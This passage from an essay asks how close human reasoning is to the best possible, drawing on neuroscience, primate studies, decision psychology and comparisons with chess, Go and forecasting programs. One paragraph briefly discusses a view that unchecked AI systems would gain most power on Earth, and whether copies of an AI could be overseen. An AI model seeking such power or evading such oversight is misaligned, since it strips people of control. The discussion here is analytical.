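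*Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution* (Hartley, 2011), a TechRadar article, said that our brains may have reached their maximum capacity for intelligence, and quoted Laughlin in support. But in the quotation, Laughlin said only that the need for energy limits the brain's performance and determines its design. He told Scientific American that he doubted there was any hard limit like the speed of light, and that diminishing returns were more likely.

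All these estimates are about brains made of neurons and small enough for a neck to support. An engineer can use metal and glass, fill a warehouse with them, and draw as much power as a town. Signals also travel far faster in wires than in nerves. Evolution can't switch materials like this, because it can only modify parts that already exist. Cochrane and colleagues expected silicon to get past the limit they found. The blog post *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the energy used by the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the minimum possible, but it takes the layout of that wiring as given.

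Some evidence suggests that the layout is good too. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation, even though their brains look nothing alike. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. But this argument may not apply to abstract reasoning such as algebra, which humans have done for only a few thousand years, while these lineages have been seeing and navigating for hundreds of millions.

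### The first species to build a civilization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably nearer to the bottom of the useful range of intelligence than the top. He called us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and said we filled that role because we got there first.

*How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues from the pace of evolution. Brains like a chimpanzee's took about five million years to become human ones, and the change was gradual. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A species clever enough to start a civilization therefore does so almost at once by evolution's standards, before it has time to get much cleverer. This means a species with a new civilization should be only just clever enough to have built one. It would be an odd coincidence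 if that minimum were also the most intelligence that physics allows.

The difference in pace is large. Brains grew by roughly 950 cubic centimetres in the last 2.5 million years, and at that average rate 12,000 years would add less than five. But the argument assumes that intelligence was still rising when civilization began, and fossils make this doubtful. Skulls from Morocco show that people had brains of about modern size 300,000 years ago, and Neanderthal brains were at least as big. If intelligence levelled off long before farming, we know only that it was above the minimum needed for civilization, and it could have been well above. Farming also began separately in the Middle East, China and the Americas within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that people had been clever enough for a long time and needed a better climate or more accumulated know-how.

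So the argument is weak evidence that we are near the minimum. I think it is better evidence that we are not at the maximum, because that conclusion depends little on whether brains were still growing or had stopped.

If human brains had stopped evolving to be larger, the most likely reason is that the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed the need for more food. The brain size that was best for a forager has no special connection with the best possible reasoning.

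### Skalse's answer: a step that happens once

Language lets each generation start from what the last one knew, and this alone might explain most of our lead over other animals. The AI researcher Joar Skalse makes this point in *How Smart Are Humans?* to question whether greater intelligence was what mattered. People often infer that AI will go far beyond us because a modest change to an ape's brain led to spacecraft, and another might achieve as much again. Apes have not built spacecraft, but people without language couldn't have done so either. Nobody knows what orangutans with language would eventually manage, and Skalse would not be surprised if they outcompeted humans without it.

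Skalse hypothesizes that people are born with an ability for complex language that other species completely lack, but are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times. A species can acquire language only once, so AI could not repeat that leap. AI might still be well ahead of us eventually, but Skalse expects "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

There is little good evidence about people without language. Skalse discusses Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation. When she was 14, researchers put her mental age at between five and eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, which could have held her back by itself. Some deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared sign language provide better evidence. They hold jobs and handle money, yet researchers reported in 2011 that they could not reliably hold up the right number of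 fingers for groups of more than three objects. They lacked a way of counting that other people learn as children.

### Apes and toddlers

If Skalse is right, small children should reason about objects much as apes do, but learn far better from other people. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. The apes and children all did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

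| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The social gap is very large. The tie on physical tasks is less certain because it depends on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children would average 73% and the chimpanzees 68%. The children were also better at working out hidden causes, such as using a noise to tell which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may be understanding causes that can't be seen, such as other people's thoughts.

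Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that comparisons like this are unfair to the apes. The apes were in cages and the children weren't, and the apes had spent much less time around people who point at things. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. This criticism weakens the case that humans are born with special social skills, but it strengthens Skalse's broader point, since on this account upbringing explains even more of the human lead.

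A more serious problem for Skalse is that the tests may not measure what a large brain is for. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than chimpanzees, and found largely similar scores. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found the same for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. If ravens can tie with chimpanzees, then a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers doesn't show that their minds are nearly equal. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the toddlers had most of their mental development ahead of them, so comparing the two can't separate what culture adds to a child after that age from what a growing brain adds.

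Social learning and general intelligence may not be separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, with those of the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatran animals were better at solving problems on their own. This fits the idea that when animals can learn a lot from each other, evolution favours better learning of every kind. If so, language might have come with a large improvement in reasoning. Someone replying to Skalse makes a similar point by asking whether a monkey with perfect communication, but no other improvement, could learn calculus.

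### Neurons, and differences between people

Brain size alone predicts intelligence poorly. A cow's brain is over 100 times as big as a mouse's, but cows aren't any smarter. In most mammals, bigger brains have bigger neurons, but in primates neuron size hardly changes, so a large primate brain holds far more neurons than another mammal's brain of the same size. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

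Neuron counts don't fully explain why humans are more intelligent than other animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cortex has under 6 billion, compared with our 16 billion. That difference seemed to explain our greater intelligence until researchers counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, though some neuroscientists doubt the method. If the count is right, human intelligence depends on something besides the number of cortical neurons, possibly hands or language, since whales have no hands and, as far as anyone knows, no language like ours.

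The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. This counts against the view that language explains nearly all of the difference in intelligence between the two species, because brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection would not have kept enlarging them for two million years unless the growth was useful. Larger brains may have been useful mainly for storing and using culture, but that would still require a better ability to learn.

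People also differ greatly from each other, and language can't explain this because nearly everyone has it. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found in 2015 that brain volume has a correlation of about 0.24 with IQ, so it accounts for only about 6% of the differences. Wiring may matter more. In a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel and described in Scientific American, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate steps tended to have higher IQs. Brains of the same size and materials can evidently reason much better or worse, so most people are not held back by the limits on size and energy.

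The best human reasoners may not be at the limit of what human biology allows. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 variants matter equally and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each. The average person has 500 of the better versions, and only about one in a million has more than 575. Nobody who has ever lived would have come close to 1,000. The effects surely wouldn't keep adding up all the way to 1,000, and some variants that help reasoning probably do harm elsewhere. But the calculation shows why we can't judge the limits of human intelligence from the cleverest person alive.

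### Copying, speed and the brain's methods

The most direct reply to Skalse is that language did make the difference, but machines can pass on knowledge much better. Training a student to become an outstanding scientist takes decades and usually fails. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can make an exact copy of everything the model has learned. Two machine minds might also be able to merge, which would let them share far more than a conversation does. If human language is a crude way of passing on knowledge, the step that Skalse thinks happened once could happen again. Another reply to *How Smart Are Humans?* is that a genius running 10,000 times faster, on 10,000 times as many processors, would be a god for all practical purposes.

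Skalse agrees that copying and speed would give machines vast advantages, and even that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on Earth. He thinks the source of the advantage still matters, because people could stop copies of a near-human AI from communicating and check each one's work, whereas checking the work of a single mind far beyond ours might be impossible. His critic answered that a large group of such copies would be just as hard to oversee. Skalse has the stronger argument on how good reasoning can get. A thousand copies of a mediocre chess player wouldn't play like a grandmaster, because copying only spreads what a model already knows, including its mistakes.

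*Limits to Learning* raises a further doubt about copying, arguing that intelligence depends mostly on the data and culture available to a mind, whatever the mind is made of. If so, a machine that had absorbed everything people know would have to discover new things as slowly as we do. That is right about facts nobody has observed, but one learner can still learn much more than another from the same data.

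Skalse also argues that learning from data is a computation that requires some minimum amount of work. He suggests that the brain's methods may be roughly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method could do better at one mental task without doing worse at another or using more resources. If so, AI could not keep improving itself just by finding cleverer methods. It would have to add memory, data and processors, which people can control, and the result would look more like very fast economic growth than an intelligence explosion.

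Nobody knows whether the brain's methods are close to the best possible. Skalse compares the brain to a program for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT, which engineers can improve in many ways but which, he says, must take exponential time on the worst cases unless P equals NP. Strictly, if P and NP differ, that rules out only methods whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Methods much better than exhaustive search could still exist. A proof about worst cases is also weak evidence of how close the brain is to the best method for the problems it usually faces.

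One critic thinks people are plainly bad at some modern tasks, and cites how slowly AI researchers adopted ReLU. ReLU is a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A paper in *Nature* described its benefits for artificial neural networks in 2000, but researchers ignored it for about a decade, and by 2015 nearly everyone used it. Skalse replies that any reasoner with limited computing has to skim most of what it reads, so even an optimal one would miss things that look obvious afterwards. That is true, but an optimal reasoner would presumably not need ten years to look again at a one-line change that is easy to test. Hardware may also have contributed to the delay, since the computers of 2000 could not train the large networks in which ReLU helps most.

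Skalse's suggestion is most plausible for vision and movement, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. It is least plausible for mathematics, programming and designing experiments, which are far too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for them.

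## Laboratory experiments: how close people come to the best possible answer

In some laboratory tasks, people draw nearly the best possible conclusions from what they see and feel. Psychologists test this with ideal-observer analysis. They choose a task simple enough that they can calculate the best strategy, and measure how noisy a person's senses are. Then they compare the person's answers with those of an ideal observer, a hypothetical reasoner that gets equally noisy signals and makes the best possible use of them. A short-sighted person can therefore match the ideal observer by drawing the best conclusions a blurred image allows.

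### Combining sight and touch

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four people to judge the height of a bar about 55 millimetres tall by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. The bar was virtual. A screen showed it in three dimensions while two small robotic devices pushed back against the finger and thumb, so the experimenters could make a bar look 58 millimetres tall but feel 52 millimetres tall.

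When two measurements disagree, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the more reliable one counts for more. If σ_S and σ_T are the typical errors of sight and touch (their standard deviations), the rule is:

estimate = w × sight + (1 − w) × touch, where w = (1/σ_S²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_T²)

Suppose the typical error is 2 millimetres by sight and 4 by touch. Then w is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16), or 0.8, and the best estimate for the mismatched bar is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 millimetres. The typical error of this estimate is about 1.8 millimetres, slightly less than by sight alone. No other weights give a smaller typical error if neither sense is biased and their errors are independent.

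Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots that formed the image. With a clear image, people could detect height differences of about 4%, but with the noisiest image they needed about 20%. By touch alone they needed 8.5%. From these figures, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest. As the image got noisier, people relied more on touch, much as the formula predicts, and with both senses they were about as precise as the formula allows. They saw each bar for only a second, the noise changed unpredictably from one bar to the next, and nobody told them whether they were right.

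Other experiments have found the same skill in different tasks. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* reports that people adjust how much they rely on sight and touch to suit the tool they are holding, since some tools make size harder to feel. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* finds that people also optimally weight two kinds of touch signal, those from the skin and those about the position of the fingers. But people gained less than the formula predicts in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, where thirty people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better of the two alone.

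### Where perception falls short

Researchers who study how people combine the senses usually expect to find optimal behaviour, so they may underreport failures. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) collected examples of suboptimal performance from virtually every kind of perceptual task. In some experiments people relied too much or too little on one sense, and in others they did no better with two sources of information than with one.

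Averages can hide these failures, because one person's bias can cancel another's and make the group look close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted left or right. Each person came for four sessions, and in 57 of the 68 sessions the answers leaned significantly towards one side.

People also misjudge how long to spend on a task. When they can earn more by answering more questions in a fixed time, they usually spend too long on each one. They spend longest on the hardest questions, though they would earn more by moving on. But when people search for targets that are rare and dangerous to miss, they stop too soon, even if they are airport screeners or doctors checking scans for tumours. In two experiments, people searched for longer and missed fewer targets after practising with feedback on a set that had many targets,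 so they had evidently been able to do better all along.

Strategies close to the best one often earn almost as much, so a departure from the best strategy can be easy to detect but make little difference to the result. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) reported a more serious loss in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*. They ran four experiments in which people chose among several possible answers instead of the usual two, and concluded that most of the information in the sensory signal was lost before the decision. Most decisions outside the laboratory also involve more than two options, so the near-perfect scores may be partly due to how simple the tasks were.

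### Linda, the lawyers and the engineers

People do much worse on some problems that they have to reason about in words and numbers. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 50% and the second's was 55%. But anyone who says 50% for a sketch from the first pool should say about 84% for the same sketch from the second, because the odds that it describes an engineer are more than five times higher. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. The base rate here is the share of engineers in the pool.

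Ten years later Kahneman and Tversky described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

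The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such questions present information in a form people rarely meet. One example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. When researchers asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a question like this in 1978, the most common answer was that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The correct answer is about 2%, which is much easier to see from counts. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about one in 51 people who test positive is ill. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested people on 15 problems of this kind in both forms. People used correct reasoning 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts.

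Counts also reduce errors on the Linda problem. In a 1988 experiment by Klaus Fiedler, people imagined 100 women like her and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The error rate fell from 91% to 22%. Some of the original error may come from the wording, because people can take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. But Kahneman and Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig found in experiments together that counts don't always remove the fallacy.

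Gigerenzer's reply defends people's common sense better than it defends their reasoning, because percentages and counts contain the same information and an ideal reasoner would get the same answer from either. Even with counts, people reasoned correctly less than half the time. But changing the wording takes very little effort and nearly triples the success rate, and people can learn to make the change themselves.

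*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* tries to explain why the same people are so good at weighing sight against touch but so bad at weighing a personality sketch against a base rate. It proposes that people overlook the noise in their own thinking. Someone who doesn't realise how unreliable his reading of the sketch is will trust it too much and won't see why he needs the base rate.

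### When is it worth thinking longer?

Thinking takes time and effort, so some errors may be cheaper to make than to avoid. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a method for explaining how people think. From all the ways of thinking that a human brain can carry out, the method picks the one, h, with the largest value of:

expected benefit of the result of h − expected cost of the thinking h requires

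Thinking takes time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution and learning have usually solved the problem of how much thinking a decision is worth, and left people with simple rules, such as Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option. So people don't have to solve it before each decision, which would itself take a lot of thinking.

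When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, people often make the mistake of predicting heads on only 70% of throws. Other animals often behave similarly when two options pay off with different probabilities. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues asked how long someone should think if thinking consists of imagining possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome is a mental sample, and likelier outcomes come to mind more often. Someone who acts on a single sample will therefore predict heads about 70% of the time, which may explain the mistake.

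Suppose a person faces a long series of different two-way choices. In some the better option is right barely half the time, in others almost always, and every probability between 50% and 100% is equally common. Someone who always picked the better option would be right 75% of the time. Someone who takes an odd number of samples, k, and goes with the majority will be right with probability 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). If each sample takes one second and carrying out each choice takes ten, the results are:

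| Samples per choice | Choices that are right | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 67% | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 |
| 5 | 71% | 171 |
| 25 | 74% | 76 |

One sample is best here, because more thinking improves each choice only slightly and leaves time for far fewer choices. If samples took a tenth of a second, the best number would be five. Someone who makes only one choice, with a lot at stake, should think for much longer. The argument also doesn't fit the coin example well. After a hundred throws, a player could remember that heads comes up more often and say "heads" every time, which would be more accurate and take less thought than sampling.

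### Can the theory be wrong?

Theorists can explain almost any mistake as a reasonable choice if they are free to assume preferences that the experiment didn't measure. People who take too long over easy judgements may value being right for its own sake, while screeners who stop too early may put extra value on speed. Rahnev and Denison list both explanations, and each might be true. But a theorist who can choose between them after seeing the results never has to conclude that people reasoned badly.

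Under the procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend, a researcher whose prediction fails revises the assumed goal or the assumed limits of the mind and tries again. They describe resource rationality as a method for finding explanations and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This is a fair defence of the method, but because researchers can keep revising their assumptions until a model fits, a successful model is, by itself, weak evidence that people think as well as their brains allow.

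Experiments can still show that particular versions of the theory are wrong. A researcher can measure how much weight people give to saving time or effort in one task, then use the same figure to predict their behaviour in another. The practice experiments on rare targets were a test of this kind, because people could not have improved so easily if a fixed limit on their attention had caused the misses.

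### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses nearly a century of measurements to estimate that people act on information at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers.

Their simplest example is a very good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about one bit. So the rate is:

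2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Meister told *The Transmitter*, a neuroscience news site, that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 strings of letters each second (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Typing random letters is much slower, which shows that the typist relies on the predictability of English.

Fingers are not the main limit. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so knowing which one it is takes 65 bits. One champion needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube, which works out at 11.8 bits a second before he made any of the solving moves. Zheng and Meister's other estimates include:

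| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. The six million colour-detecting cells in an eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or about 1.6 billion in total. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ bits a second, about a hundred million times the rate at which people act.

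The last three rows of the table show that "about 10" is a loose description. Speech is perhaps the most important of them, because people evolved to do it and do it all day. Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. The estimate of 39 bits a second accounts for how well each syllable predicts the next, but not for how the rest of the sentence and the topic make speech more predictable. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's estimate of one bit a character and get only 13 bits a second for a talk at a comfortable pace. *Vision (2025)* cites a figure from the 1950s of about 40 bits a second for what people recognise by sight. The true rate for these activities could easily be several times 10, but that would make little difference to a hundred-million-fold gap.

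Another objection is that the estimate leaves out everything people do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, even with just 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions and read ten times a second. A body could express that much only if every joint moved independently. A walker's joints move together in a repeating pattern, so the walker chooses far fewer than 465 bits a second.

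Zheng and Meister also considered whether the brain might learn a great deal from the senses unconsciously. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to see mostly vertical lines. Narrowing the range of expected angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about two bits of information (log₂(180/40)), although it changes a large area of the brain. In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Neith quotes Meister as saying that he knows of no case in which unconscious processing made someone learn or respond much faster than expected. But the economist Colin Camerer told Neith that experiments may not show everything unconscious processing can do, and suggested studying people with extraordinary skills.

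The estimate also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into a decision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds? (2026)* explains that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about five bits, or 0.0014 bits a second. A grandmaster and a beginner would both get this score. The estimate of 10 bits a second is therefore evidence that people take in and express conclusions slowly, but it is almost no evidence of how good those conclusions are.

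### A few items, one task

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind while thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is closer to four when people can't rehearse the items or group them together. But a single item can contain a lot. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage, so it came from having learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single items, not from a bigger working memory.

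A small working memory might have advantages. *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System* describes cognitive load theory, which treats "narrow limits of change" as a principle that human thinking shares with evolution by natural selection. Four new items have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and a learner who doesn't yet know which orders make sense could never try them all. More capacity might therefore not help a beginner much. The argument is less convincing for an expert who can already tell which combinations are worth trying. Both can write down what they can't remember, but they still have to bring the items back to mind a few at a time to see how they fit together.

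People also struggle to make two decisions at once. Suppose someone has to press a key when a tone sounds and name a letter when one appears, and each response needs 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose the response and 100 to begin it. Either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but can't start choosing what to say until 300, when the choice about the tone is finished. Naming the letter therefore takes 550 milliseconds, 150 more than it would alone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and it occurs even when the tasks use different senses and different muscles. With enough practice, some people can nearly eliminate it for simple pairs of tasks, probably because the responses become automatic.

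Harder thinking still seems to happen in sequence. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be less extreme if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called their inability to do so "a deep mystery". Individual neurons don't seem to be the obstacle, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person's behaviour.

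Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit goes back to the first animals with brains, which used them to follow smells towards food. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so these early animals had no use for several plans at once. Human thought may have inherited the same design. There is little direct evidence for this history, but if it is right, the limit comes from how people's ancestors lived, and a mind with a different design needn't have it.

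### Best for a brain or best for any mind

Lieder and Griffiths illustrate their theory with a drawing in which each dot is a possible mind. A thick line marks the best that a mind with human resources could do, and minds with unlimited computing power can lie beyond it. Experiments on resource rationality measure how close people are to the line, not how far beyond it other minds could go.

In the example of mental samples, a person who needs a second for each sample does best by taking one, and is right 67% of the time. A mind that could take a thousand samples a second would do best by taking 57, and would be right almost 75% of the time. Both are perfectly resource-rational, but the second reasons better because thinking takes it less time. Even so, its advantage is modest. It makes 267 right choices an hour instead of 218, and no mind could make more than 270, because chance limits accuracy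 and each choice still takes ten seconds to carry out.

For other tasks the difference is enormous. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers in one's head is so slow and unreliable that, by the standard of resource rationality, refusing to try is the right decision. A phone can do the multiplication in less than a thousandth of a second.

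## People compared with machines in games, forecasting, persuasion and paid work

If a machine beats the best people at a task using the same information, those people weren't at the peak. If it only matches them, either both have reached the limit or the machine will go on to surpass them. If it loses, people may still be far from the peak, because the machine may be bad at the task.

### Chess positions with known answers

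Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. A program starts from the positions where the game is over and works backward one move at a time until it has labelled every position a win, a draw or a loss. The finished list is called a tablebase.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase of perfect play to check human moves in chess endings with six or fewer pieces. They called a move a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. Even the best players blundered at a measurable rate, although chess textbooks cover these endings at length.

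Anderson and colleagues also compared how well the player's skill, the time left and the difficulty of the position predicted blunders. As a simple measure of difficulty, they counted the legal moves and how many of those were blunders. Difficulty predicted errors clearly better than skill or time did. Some of the amateur errors must have come from haste, since they concentrated on games that gave each player three minutes in total.

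In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne, one of the strongest chess players in the United States, played a computer for a bet, with plenty of time to think. The computer used a tablebase that the computer scientist Ken Thompson had built for queen against rook, an ending that experts considered an easy win for the queen. Browne took the queen and had 50 moves to win a position that perfect play wins in 31. The computer defended in ways no human would, and Browne failed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and succeeded on the 50th move.

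Nobody has a tablebase for the full game, but engines show that there is a lot of room above people. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Usually fewer than five people in the world have chess ratings above 2,800, while the best engines are rated around 3,600 on the lists that computer-chess testers keep. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, so a world champion could expect about two draws and no wins in a hundred games against one of these engines. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines.

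The best chess engines may be close to perfect play themselves. Organisers of computer tournaments often start games from lopsided positions, because the top engines would otherwise draw nearly every game. In draughts (checkers), a much simpler game, the American champion Marion Tinsley also came close to perfect play. Researchers proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to a program.

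### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how professionals played before and after that match. It covered 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, a program stronger than any person compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

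The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began leaving familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs arrived, novel moves (those that created a never-before-seen sequence) scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference shrank to 0.09.

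Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, and found improvement even where memorising would be hard. The 60% or so of moves that differed from the program's choice had improved. So had moves made just after an opponent did something the program wouldn't have done, and most moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

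A weakness of using a program as the judge is that players who learned to imitate it would score better whether or not they had become stronger. But programs like this one beat every professional, so playing more like them probably did help. If so, the record was flat from 1950 to 2016 because players had settled on a shared style and nobody could show them its flaws, not because they had reached their limit.

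The programs do not play Go perfectly either. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by using a trick that another program had found.

### Experts, formulas and the lives of 4,000 families

Even simple statistical formulas often match or beat professionals at prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate in nearly half of them, and the experts in only eight.

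Formulas are more consistent than experts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to individual clinical psychologists' diagnoses, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Suppose an expert's ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, and a fifth of the variation in the ratings is random, from tiredness or the order of the cases. A formula that weighs the evidence as the expert does, but without the randomness, would have a correlation of 0.40/√0.8, or about 0.45. Experts do better when a case has a rare but decisive feature, as in Meehl's example of a man who goes to the cinema every week but is unlikely to go this week because he has just broken his leg.

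These results show that experts were below the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, looked for it by setting many teams the same problem. They gave 160 teams data on about 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The score was:

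R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. For example, a typical error of 0.60 points in a child's grades would fall to about 0.54. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the most complicated methods.

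The 160 teams may all have ended up near the same low score partly because some of the error was irreducible. A child's grades at 15 may depend on a teacher or an illness that nobody could have foreseen at nine. But some of the error was probably a failure to learn, because the teams could train their models on only about 2,000 families, too few to find a complicated pattern among 13,000 variables. Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The ceiling applies only to predictions made from the survey, and someone who knew a family well might do better.

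In breast screening, by contrast, the X-rays contain information that doctors miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed fell from 26.2% to 19.5%, so about a quarter of the misses were avoidable.

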